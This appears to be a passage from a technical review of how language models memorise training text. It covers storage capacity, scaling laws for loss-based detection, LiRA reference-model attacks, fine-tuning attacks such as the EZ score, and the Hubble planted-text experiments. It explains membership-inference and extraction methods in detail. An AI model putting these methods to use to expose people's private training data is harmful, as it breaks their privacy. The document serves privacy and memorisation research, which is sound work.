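Real texts share patterns, and a model can save space by learning the patterns instead of the texts. To see when this happens, Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment, again with sequences of 64 tokens, on FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages from which its makers had already removed many duplicates. Cutting pages to 64 tokens creates new duplicates, because different pages may open with the same words. The researchers removed these too, so that a sequence they counted once would not appear several times in the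 training set.

Memorisation per sequence fell as the training set grew, and was higher in larger models. With random tokens, total memorisation stays at its plateau as more sequences are added, but with web text it rose until it filled the model's capacity and then declined. It declined because the model was using more of its parameters for patterns that the reference model had also learned. Past that point, average memorisation per text must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of texts.

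The loss on unseen text began to improve at about the same point, when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts, which produces generalisation. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the two changes happen at about the same ratio of data to capacity. They first described the shift to generalisation as "grokking", meaning generalisation that arrives long after a model has fitted its training data. The word does not appear in the abstract of the later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*

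Morris and colleagues also tested extraction. They gave a model the opening tokens of a training sequence and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. With 32 opening tokens and a very small training set, the model completed every sequence correctly. As the set grew, the success rate fell but levelled off above zero, at nearly the same rate as for 10,000 sequences the model had never trained on. On average, the remaining successes therefore came from generalisation rather than memorisation.

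Morris and colleagues ranked training sequences by memorisation and found some exceptions to the average. The most memorised sequences tended to contain rare words, especially words in languages other than English. One of the roughly 260,000 training sequences was Japanese text, which the model could reproduce in full from its first token. The other texts in a mostly English collection would have helped very little in predicting it, so the model could reduce its loss on that sequence only by storing it.

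These are the unusual texts that the theory of rare examples predicts. They also show that the variety of a training set matters along with its size. Morris and colleagues enlarged their sets by taking more text from the same collection, so the experiment does not show what adding more Japanese would have done.

### A scaling law for the loss attack

For the same models, Morris and colleagues measured how well a plain loss threshold could tell training sequences from unseen ones. They reported F1, which combines precision with the true-positive rate (also called recall):

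F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a test set has equal numbers of members and non-members, flagging a random half of the texts gives an F1 of 0.5. Flagging every text gives 0.67 without separating members from non-members, so F1 is a poor guide unless the threshold flags about half the texts.

Morris and colleagues then fitted a curve to predict F1 from the size of the model and of its training set:

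F1 = ½ × [1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (r + c₃))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, and r is the ratio of training set size to model capacity. According to the paper, F1 should fall to 0.5 as the training set grows without limit.

The formula printed in the June 2025 version of their paper does not do this. It defines r as capacity divided by dataset size, with c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. For an infinite dataset r would be 0, which gives an F1 of about 1.0, or perfect detection. The ratio has to be the other way up, with dataset size divided by capacity. To reproduce the predictions in the paper's own validation table, one must also exchange c₂ and c₃ and measure r in 64-token sequences per parameter. The working formula is then

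F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−33.14 × (r − 0.034))]

Morris and colleagues tested the law by training models of two larger sizes, matching the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, on datasets chosen to give F1 scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
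| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The law predicts both ends of the range well. It does worse in the middle, where the curve is steep and a small error in the ratio changes the prediction a lot. The law would give the observed 0.66 for the smaller model only if its training set were about 40% larger. The general pattern still holds across a twelvefold difference in model size. Detection was nearly perfect at 0.8 tokens per parameter and close to guessing at 7.

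The model's storage capacity helps to explain the first of these results. At 0.8 tokens per parameter, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter gives almost 300 bits for each 64-token sequence. With a loss of 3 nats per token, a sequence of that length contains about 277 bits, so the model had room for nearly the whole training set.

At 7 tokens per parameter, the model still has 33 bits of capacity per sequence, which would be ample for detection if the model used it to store individual texts and a test could measure it. The loss attack fails anyway, partly because the model has begun to use its capacity for general patterns and partly because web texts differ in difficulty. Plain loss does not correct for these differences, which can easily exceed the effect of training. The F1 scores do not show how much each factor contributes. Attacks that use reference models can reduce the effect of differences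 in difficulty, so detection may still be possible where the loss attack fails.

An F1 of 0.55 is even less useful than it looks. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, and the threshold lies midway between them, an F1 of 0.55 means that the two averages are only 0.25 standard deviations apart. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would then catch about 2% of members.

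### How far the law can be extended

Many released models were trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Morris and colleagues expect the loss attack to do no better than guessing on the average text. Their formula, taken literally, gives an F1 score less than 10⁻²² above 0.5. The gap is this small because the formula uses a logistic curve, which approaches its limit exponentially fast. The validation experiments stop at 7 tokens per parameter, and a curve that declines more slowly might fit them about as well.

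If the shift between members and non-members fell only in inverse proportion to the number of tokens per parameter, it would drop from 0.25 standard deviations at 7 tokens per parameter to about 0.018 at 100. A single 64-token text would be as hard to classify as the formula implies, but an average over several hundred thousand texts would still reveal the difference. It is therefore much safer to conclude that the loss attack fails on one typical short text than that no trace remains.

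Text length also affects detection. A 1,000-token document has about 16 times as many tokens as a 64-token sequence. If training lowered the loss by the same amount per token in both, and the tokens varied independently, the shift in standard deviations would be about four times as large for the document. A shift of 0.25 would become 1, and the AUC would rise from 0.57 to 0.76. The real gain is probably smaller, because some documents are harder to predict than others throughout, and extra length does not average out that difference.

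Other features of the experiments make detection look easier than it would be in a large model. Morris and colleagues trained their small models on the same texts many times rather than once. The random-token experiment ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model with a training set of 5,000 sequences processed each one about 400,000 times. The law therefore combines conditions that make detection easier with a short text and a weak attack, which make it harder, and no single factor can correct for all of these.

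Finally, the law has no term for the text itself, so it gives a stock phrase the same expected score as the memorised Japanese sequence, although the sequence is far more exposed to detection.

### Dataset size or the number of passes

In the random-token experiment, every model trained for the same number of steps, so doubling the training set halved the number of times the model processed each sequence. Either change could weaken memorisation. Researchers have examined the two separately in diffusion models, which learn to restore damaged examples. A text diffusion model learns to predict some of the tokens in its training text, which are hidden from it. It generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over many steps, whereas GPT-style models write from left to right.

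In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained a text diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on excerpts from Wikipedia. The training sets contained 64 to 1,024 sequences of 256 characters each, so the model had far more parameters than it needed to store them all. At intervals during training, they generated 1,024 samples and compared each with the nearest training sequence.

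In every run, the loss on unseen text first fell along with the training loss, then rose. At about the point where it began to rise, the model started to copy its training text. The number of steps before this happened grew roughly in proportion to the number of training sequences. After 524,288 steps on the largest set, the model reproduced passages with only a few wrong characters.

The number of passes over the data explains this as well as dataset size does. The program used 64 sequences per step, so one pass took one step for the smallest set and 16 steps for the largest. If the number of steps before copying starts is proportional to the size of the set, copying starts after the same number of passes for every set.

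Favero and colleagues tested whether the onset of memorisation depends on how often a network processes each example or on the size of the training set, though only in simple networks with one hidden layer. They trained networks on 128 examples, using either batches of 8 or all 128 at every step. The full batches processed each example 16 times as often per step, yet memorisation began after about the same number of steps. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test in which every step used the complete training set. All models had therefore processed each example equally often after any given number of steps, but those with larger training sets still began to memorise later.

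A short calculation shows why. In plain gradient descent, the program averages the gradients over a batch of B examples, so a single visit to an example moves the parameters along that example's gradient with a weight of η/B, where η is the step size. In T steps, the program visits each of P examples about T × B / P times. Multiplying the two gives

total weight on one example = η × T / P

The batch size cancels out because larger batches include each example more often but give it proportionally less weight each time. With a fixed number of steps, the weight on each example falls as the dataset grows, which agrees with both experiments. Favero and colleagues make the argument more rigorously for a class of simplified models. To memorise an example, such a model must learn a correction that applies only in that example's immediate neighbourhood. Since each of the P training examples contributes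 only 1/P of the average loss, learning the correction takes a time proportional to P.

A single pass, unlike training for a fixed number of steps, uses each document once, with a weight of η/B, however large the corpus is. To a first approximation, adding documents therefore does not weaken the initial effect of training on any one of them. It can still weaken the trace a document leaves in the final model, through training on similar documents and through later steps.

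### What copying leaves out

Copying is also a late and conspicuous sign of memorisation. Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces, and found that copying began after about 300 training steps for each image in the dataset. Each step used 512 images, so by then the model had seen each image about 150,000 times. The gap between training and test loss opened before copying began, and a membership test might detect fainter signs of memorisation even earlier.

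Before models began copying their training data, differences in that data had little visible effect on their output. Favero and colleagues trained two image models on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no image in common, and had both generate images from the same random starting points. Early in training the two models' images were nearly identical, so the models had mostly learned about faces in general. Later, each model's images became more like those in its own training set.

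A model can learn general patterns early in training and still end by memorising, if the dataset is small enough to store and training continues. This order need not contradict the results of Morris and colleagues, whose models generalised only after they had run out of capacity to memorise. They compared finished models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas the diffusion experiments followed one model during training.

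A model also needs enough examples to learn the patterns in its data. Favero and colleagues showed this with an artificial language whose rules they had written. Learning it took roughly 4,000 example strings. A model trained on 256 strings produced grammatical output only once it was copying its training data, while one trained on 16,384 produced new grammatical strings well before it began to copy.

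These results may not apply in detail to GPT-style models. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, gave diffusion and GPT-style models comparable prompts and found that the diffusion models leaked substantially less memorised personal information. The number of training steps before copying begins could therefore differ considerably between the two, even if it grows with the dataset in both.

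Larger models also start memorising sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width of the network roughly halved the time before copying began. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), larger transformers needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, and a model that had already memorised some random sequences needed fewer presentations to memorise new ones. The largest models could memorise a sequence after a single presentation, so training for only one pass over the data does not rule out memorisation.

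## Attacks that use many reference models

In small models, a plain loss threshold does little better than guessing once there are about seven training tokens per parameter. By then, a single text may leave too faint a trace, or loss may be a poor way to detect it. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) helps distinguish these explanations because it measures each text's difficulty directly, by training many models with and without that text. If even LiRA does poorly, the trace is probably weak.

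### How LiRA works

Ideally, Carlini and colleagues explain, a likelihood ratio would compare how probable the model's exact parameters are with and without the text in its training set. Nobody can calculate that for a neural network, so LiRA replaces the parameters with a single number, such as the model's loss on the text. It has four steps:

1. The attacker gathers a pool of texts that includes the ones in question, draws a random half of it, and trains a reference model on that half with the same design and settings as the target model.
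2. The attacker repeats this many times, drawing a new random half each time. With 128 reference models, each text is in the training sets of about 64 of them.
3. For one text, the attacker computes the loss under every reference model. She fits one normal curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text and another to the losses of the rest.
4. She computes the target model's loss on the text, s, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

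Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training data. The same reference models can be used for every text in the pool, so testing a million texts takes no more training than testing one.

Suppose that a text has an average loss of 3.20 nats per token under the models that trained without it and 3.16 under those that trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups. The target model's loss on it is 3.15. When the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

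ln Λ = [(s − μ_out)² − (s − μ_in)²] / (2σ²) = (0.05² − 0.01²) / (2 × 0.03²) ≈ 1.33

where μ_out and μ_in are the two averages. Λ is then about 3.8, and someone who started with even odds would now put the chance of membership at 79%.

A second text also has a loss of 3.15 under the target model, but its two averages are 3.10 and 3.08. The same formula gives −1.33, so Λ is about 0.26, which is evidence against membership. A loss threshold would classify both texts the same way because the target model has the same loss on each.

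This correction can make an attack much more accurate. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences. On an even mix of members and non-members, the loss attack was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. LiRA, with 256 reference models, was right 65.6% of the time, but it identified only 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

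If an attacker learns of a disputed text only after training her reference models, she has none that trained on it. She can instead use offline LiRA, a variant that fits only the "out" curve and tests whether the target model's loss is unusually low for a model that never trained on the text. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it caught at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at the same false-positive rate.

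### Thousands of models trained on web text

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied LiRA on a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on samples of C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. The largest training sets held 50 million examples, drawn from a pool of 100 million. Examples averaged about 400 tokens.

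Against a model with 140 million parameters and 7 million training examples, going from 8 to 64 reference models raised LiRA's AUC by 7.6%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. The later experiments used 128. RMIA, a rival attack that uses reference models but also compares the disputed text with a sample of other texts, did better than LiRA when there were few reference models and worse when there were many. Neither attack reached an AUC of 0.7 against this model.

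In the main experiment, each model made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla study of training efficiency recommends this ratio for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

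Every model retained some trace of its training texts, at a ratio where the law that Morris and colleagues fitted to the loss attack predicts performance almost exactly at chance. The loss attack therefore fails partly because of its own limits, though the texts here were also about six times as long as theirs. The trace is still weak. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.699 means that the average scores of members and non-members are 0.74 standard deviations apart, and the attack would identify about 6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

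Hayes and colleagues expected similar results at every size because the ratio of data to parameters was the same, but the AUC rose, fell and rose again as the models got larger. This is weak evidence that a model with 489 million parameters is safer than one with 302 million, because the AUC also varied between runs at the same size. In a separate run with a different learning rate, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model after one pass was 0.573 instead of 0.683, a difference equal to most of the spread in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate and to variation between runs. The shape of the learning-rate schedule had much less effect, with four versions giving AUCs between 0.660 and 0.676.

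### Dataset size, model size and repetition

To isolate the effect of dataset size, Hayes and colleagues kept the model at 140 million parameters and varied the training set from 50,000 to 10 million examples, again with a single pass. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million examples, or roughly 3 tokens per parameter, and was below 0.7 for very small and very large sets. The decline after the peak agrees with the theory that each document leaves a weaker trace, on average, in a larger corpus, but the rise before it is the opposite of what the storage bound would suggest.

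They then fixed the training set at about 8.3 million examples and varied the size of the model. At each false-positive rate they examined, LiRA detected a larger share of members in larger models. This is consistent with the storage bound, since a larger model can store more about each text. It also helps explain the uneven results in the previous table, where the dataset and the model grew together and had opposing effects.

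Repetition had a larger effect than either. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters for one pass over a full dataset, then trained the same design for two passes over half of it. Both runs processed the same number of tokens, but the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Assuming normal curves, the separation between members and non-members rose from 0.43 to 0.93 standard deviations. This is close to the doubling expected from the gradient arithmetic for half as many examples and the same number of steps.

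The AUC continued to rise with further passes over the training data. A model with 140 million parameters went from an AUC of 0.573 after one pass over 7 million examples to 0.797 after ten. With only about 500,000 examples, a model of the same design reached 0.864 after two passes and 0.944 after three, and detection was nearly perfect from the thirteenth pass onward. At the very lowest false-positive rates, however, LiRA sometimes identified fewer members after a later pass than after an earlier one.

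Removing duplicate examples from C4 barely changed the AUC, which was 0.680 instead of 0.683. The procedure removed only about 4% of the examples, so we can infer little from this about stricter cleaning or about texts that occur many times.

### Why one pass over a small dataset can leave little trace

A model reveals less about 50,000 texts than about a million, probably because one pass over 50,000 texts is very little training. The run on 7 million examples ended at around step 60,000, or about 120 examples per step. If the batch size was the same, the run on 50,000 examples lasted only about 400 steps.

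Early in training, a model is still learning which words are common and how they usually combine, and it can do so from nearly any text. The gradients of all texts then point in much the same direction, so a step on another text lowers the loss on a text x almost as much as a step on x itself. Models trained on x therefore have almost the same loss on x as models trained on another text in its place, and LiRA can barely detect whether x was in the training data.

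Once the model has learned the common patterns, more of the gradient on x reflects what is specific to x, so training on x leaves a more distinctive trace. This would explain the rise towards a million examples. This explanation is an inference from how gradient descent works, and the experiment did not test it separately.

More direct evidence for the decline in larger datasets comes from Hayes and colleagues, who plotted how confidently LiRA recognised each member against the step at which the model had processed it. In the run on 7 million examples, the average confidence was close to 0.5 for most of training, so LiRA could hardly tell those members from non-members. The average rose only for texts processed near the end. In a longer run, these late texts make up a smaller share of the training data, so the average over all members falls.

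This dip for small datasets does not appear in experiments that train models to saturation, because the many extra passes let the model memorise individual texts. Hayes and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale when they made 20 passes over 500,000 examples. A small dataset is therefore easy to attack if the developer repeats it often enough, but not because of its size alone.

### Verdicts that change when the developer trains again

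An AUC measures an attack's performance across many texts, but a dispute may concern only one. In the conference version of *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes and colleagues examined whether LiRA would classify a text the same way if the developer had trained the model again on the same data.

They trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same 500,000 or so texts. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the batches. They then attacked all 127 with one set of 128 reference models. The AUC was very stable, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but many individual verdicts were not. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues used the flip rate, the chance that two of the target models receive different verdicts on the same text. If LiRA flags a text in a share θ of the models, then

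flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ)

which is 0 when the verdict never changes and 0.5 when it is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

With the threshold set to flag 2% of non-members, a statistical test could not distinguish LiRA's verdicts from coin tosses for 18.4% of members. LiRA flagged each of these texts in between 52 and 75 of the 127 models. The flip rate was at least 0.4 for 39.8% of members. Batch order probably explains part of this variation, since the same text may come near the end of one training run and near the beginning of another.

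Hayes and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that a correct verdict on such a text is luck and not a reliable inference. Suppose that LiRA flags a particular text in half of the models that trained on it and in 2% of those that did not. A flag would then multiply the odds of membership by 25, even though LiRA would often fail to flag the text after a second training run. The lack of a flag would only roughly halve the odds, so a negative result from one model is weak evidence that a developer did not use a text. The experiment could not measure both rates for the same text, because each text was a member in either all 127 runs or none.

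LiRA's highest scores were not very reliable either. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring texts for a model with 140 million parameters, from a pool in which half the texts were members. Only 713 of the 1,000 were members. The attack may be weakest in such extreme cases, because it has to extrapolate normal curves fitted to a few dozen losses far beyond the range of those losses.

Hayes and colleagues used the same 1,000 texts to test whether texts that are easier to detect are also easier to extract. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was about 0.0067, and for most of the texts it was below 10⁻⁴³. They found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction.

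A trace can be large enough to detect and still far too small for extraction. However, some of the features that helped detection resemble those that help extraction. The members LiRA identified most confidently tended to be longer than the others and to contain more unusual words.

### Whether a better attack could do more

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve in the same setting. The bound is persuasive for attacks that rely on a text's average loss. But a likelihood ratio is the best possible test only for the information it is given, and LiRA reduces the model's behaviour on a whole text to one number. The choice of number matters, since the AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576 when Hayes and colleagues used the model's raw output scores (logits) instead of its loss. A test that examined each token separately might also find evidence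 that is lost in the average.

There is evidence for this from fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that has already been trained and trains it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. An attacker can often obtain the original model, which makes an unusually good reference because it differs from the target only by the fine-tuning. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use it to calculate how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of each token in a text. They keep only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is wrong, and compute

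EZ = total increase / total decrease

If the increases add up to 6 nats and the decreases to 2, the score is 6/2 = 3. The score leaves out the other positions because training has little effect there. The gradient that raises the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the gradient is small when the model confidently predicts the correct token.

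Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned only an adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used datasets of three sizes, made up of 128-token passages from Wikipedia.

| Texts in the fine-tuning set | AUC, loss | AUC, loss relative to original model | AUC, EZ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

The middle and last columns use the same two models, so the difference between their results comes entirely from how the attack uses individual tokens. That difference is larger than the difference made by adding a reference model.

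All three attacks weakened at a similar rate as the dataset grew. If we assume normal curves, the separation in standard deviations fell by about half for each attack, from 0.30 to 0.15 for the loss, from 0.68 to 0.34 for the relative loss, and from 1.59 to 0.84 for the EZ score. The plan was to train for three passes at every size, so a difference in repetition is unlikely to explain the decline. The ceiling on average memorisation would have fallen to one twenty-fifth over the same range. Detectability therefore fell far more slowly than a simple division of storage among texts would suggest, at least while the datasets were small.

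The method of fine-tuning can matter more than the number of texts. On a collection of news articles, the EZ score identified 82.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when Ilić and colleagues updated all the parameters of GPT-2, but only 1.5% when they trained an adapter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

Detection also worked well after a single pass when Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-2 on 1,000 news articles, with the EZ score reaching an AUC of 0.895. For a model trained from scratch on a small dataset, detection after one pass was much less successful, even with 128 reference models. This difference fits the earlier explanation for the dip at small sizes, since a model that has already learned the common patterns of language can respond to what is particular about each text. The comparison is only suggestive, because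 the models, settings and attacks all differed.

### Obstacles to attacking full-scale models

Later work has made attacks on fine-tuned models stronger while requiring less computation. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned ten public models on three collections of text, which gave them many texts whose membership they knew. They used these texts to train a small neural network to recognise members from the token-by-token differences between a fine-tuned model and its original. Anyone can then apply this network to a new model without training more reference models. On transformers not used in its training, the network had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.887 for the EZ score.

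Neither attack is easy to apply to data from the original training run, because no earlier model had a general command of language but had not yet trained on that data. Ilić and colleagues say that detecting such data remains an open challenge for the EZ score, because the trace it leaves is much weaker and more diffuse.

LiRA does not need an earlier model, but it requires a prohibitive amount of computation at full scale. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 128 reference models would require training on nearly two quadrillion tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that it is also hard to assemble reference data with the same distribution as a corpus of this size, and that repetition and near-duplication make it unclear what counts as a member.

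A modern model may also have trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. If the decline that Hayes and colleagues observed with larger datasets continues, LiRA would do worse on the average text of such a model than in their experiments, but those experiments don't show how much worse. Direct evidence has to come from designs that need far fewer training runs, such as that of Banaei and colleagues, who build their reference models around a released model with a published training recipe.

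## The same texts planted in a smaller and a larger corpus

Researchers can avoid training hundreds of reference models by planting thousands of texts in one training run and randomly choosing how often each text appears. Comparing texts that appear different numbers of times gives the average effect of one copy, four copies and so on, but much less information about any particular text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted the same texts in two corpora, one five times the size of the other. This is the most direct test of how corpus size affects memorisation under realistic training conditions.

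### The models and the planted texts

Hubble is a family of public models with nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 3. At its core are eight models, one for each combination of three choices:

- 1 billion or 8 billion parameters
- 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens
- a corpus with or without the planted texts

Each model with planted texts therefore has an otherwise identical counterpart trained without them. The exact parameter counts are 1.2 and 8.3 billion, so the ratio of tokens to parameters ranges from 12, for the larger model on the smaller corpus, to about 420, for the smaller model on the larger corpus.

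Both corpora come from DCLM, a collection of web pages that its makers filtered for quality and deduplicated. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one after shuffling. Both contain the same mix of material, so a difference between the runs cannot come from a difference in subject matter.

Wei and colleagues chose texts that resemble the material people worry about:

- **Passages** of 1,000 characters from popular and unpopular books on Project Gutenberg, and from Wikipedia articles too recent to be in DCLM.
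- **Paraphrases**, where they planted one of two sentences with the same meaning.
- **Biographies** of invented people, written to a template with details such as a birthplace, an email address and a random identifier, and the opening sentences of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.
- **Chats** between two people, one of them under a random username.
- **Test questions** with their answers, from benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

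Each text received 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies at random, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. The texts with no copies are the non-members, so chance alone decided membership, as the membership game requires. Fewer texts received high copy counts. For every text with 256 copies, about ten have one copy and 28 have none. Each copy sits between two ordinary documents, and the average copy is just under 100 tokens long.

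The copy counts would be wrong if the web pages already contained the texts. For each planted text of more than 40 tokens, Wei and colleagues therefore searched the corpus for stretches of the text half its length. For a 200-token passage, this meant 100-token stretches starting at every fiftieth token. They removed 7,540 matching pages, fewer than one in 50,000. Test questions are often so short that this method would have removed too many pages, so they kept the pages and instead dropped any question that already appeared word for word. Shorter quotations and rewordings could still remain in the corpus.

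### Weaker memorisation in the larger corpus

Counting all copies, the planted texts total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Wei and colleagues use the term "dilution" for this effect, in which the same number of copies makes up a smaller share of the training data.

On nearly every test, the models with 8 billion parameters memorised less from the larger corpus at the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues present this comparison as graphs, so its direction is clearer than its exact size. The figures they state in words mostly describe models trained on the smaller corpus:

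| Planted text | Test | Result in the smaller corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | loss | clear effect at 4 copies (8 billion parameters) |
| Wikipedia passages | exact continuation for 100 tokens, given the first 50 | effect appears only at 16 copies (8 billion parameters) |
| Biographies | supplying a personal detail, given most of the others | close to 100% correct at 16 copies (8 billion parameters) |
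| Chats | matching a description of a person to one of ten usernames | 34% correct at 64 copies, against 10% for guessing (8 billion parameters) |
| Three benchmarks (PopQA, HellaSwag, PIQA) | share of correct answers | higher after 1 copy |

In the larger corpus, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies. Increasing model size had the opposite effect. Among models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every test, and its memorisation became measurable at fewer copies.

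The models also generalised from the planted texts. All the invented biographies follow one template, so models trained on planted biographies gave higher probability than their clean twins even to biographies that had not been planted. Anyone who compared only the two models would wrongly conclude that these unplanted biographies were in the training data. Comparing planted and unplanted biographies under the same model avoids this error.

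Such overlap badly distorted the results on ELLie, a benchmark that tests the understanding of sentences with omitted words. Many of its examples share a first sentence, and the random draw put some of these in different groups. The clean models answered almost none of the ELLie questions correctly, but models with planted texts scored above 50% even on questions that had not been planted. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was useless for studying dilution.

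### Membership tests by number of copies

Wei and colleagues tested four reference-free attacks on three kinds of planted text, using models trained on the larger corpus. Plain loss gave the following AUCs:

| Text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular books | 8 billion | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Invented biographies | 8 billion | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
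| MMLU questions | 8 billion | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unpopular books | 1 billion | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Invented biographies | 1 billion | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| MMLU questions | 1 billion | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |

The values for one copy are even weaker evidence than they look, because the texts in one group may by chance be slightly easier to predict than those in another. That difference alone can move the AUC away from 0.5. The clean twin with 8 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.522 for the book passages in the one-copy group, although it had trained on none of them. More than half of the apparent effect of one copy on these passages could therefore be chance.

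Min-K%++ detected single copies somewhat better. Its AUCs in the larger model were 0.545 for books, 0.571 for biographies and 0.580 for MMLU, while the clean twin's were between 0.500 and 0.517. One copy among 500 billion tokens therefore left a measurable trace on average, but the trace was of little use for detecting a single text. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.58 would detect about 2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

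Planted biographies quickly became easier to detect when they were repeated. On the same assumption, the loss scores of planted and unplanted biographies in the larger model were 0.13 standard deviations apart at one copy, 0.55 at four and 1.8 at sixteen, so the gap grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The larger model's AUCs at 4 and 16 copies are broadly similar to the smaller model's at 16 and 64, so a model with seven times as many parameters needed about a quarter as many copies.

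At very high copy counts, Min-K%++ did worse than plain loss. For book passages with 256 copies, its AUC was 0.949, while plain loss separated the groups perfectly. Wei and colleagues call this surprising. A likely reason is that Min-K%++ divides by a standard deviation that is close to zero when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, which makes the score unstable.

Texts planted only once were hard to detect even with a reference model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the clean twin as the reference for the larger model. After one copy, the AUC was 0.529 for MMLU questions and no higher than 0.560 on two other benchmarks. The paper describes the twin as an upper bound for the simpler attacks, but Min-K%++, which uses no reference model, did better on MMLU. It reached 0.563 at one copy and 0.789 at sixteen,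 compared with 0.529 and 0.741 for the twin.

The twin is probably a noisy reference. Two models trained on almost identical data still make slightly different predictions, and the twins sometimes gave different answers to test questions that neither had trained on. In a short text, such differences can easily hide the effect of one copy. But Banaei and colleagues detected single exposures much better with a different model, documents and reference, so the differences need not hide the effect in every setting.

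Single copies also did little to inflate benchmark results. In simulated tests where 30% of the MMLU questions came from the planted set, the model's score was typically wrong by 1.8 percentage points if each of those questions had been planted once, and by 13.1 points if each had been planted 64 or 256 times.

### Size, relative frequency and forgetting

Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, one copy in the smaller corpus would be as easy to detect as five in the larger. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the AUC for a biography that appears once should then be a little above 0.65 in the smaller corpus, compared with 0.54 in the larger. Wei and colleagues report membership results only for the larger corpus, so they do not test this prediction, but anyone could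 test it because the models are public.

Two corpus sizes are not enough to establish the rule, because a longer run changes more than the relative frequency of a text:

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Planted copies per batch, on average | 17 | 3.4 |
| Steps between copies of a text with 256 copies, on average | 188 | 932 |
| Steps remaining after a single copy, on average | 24,000 | 119,000 |

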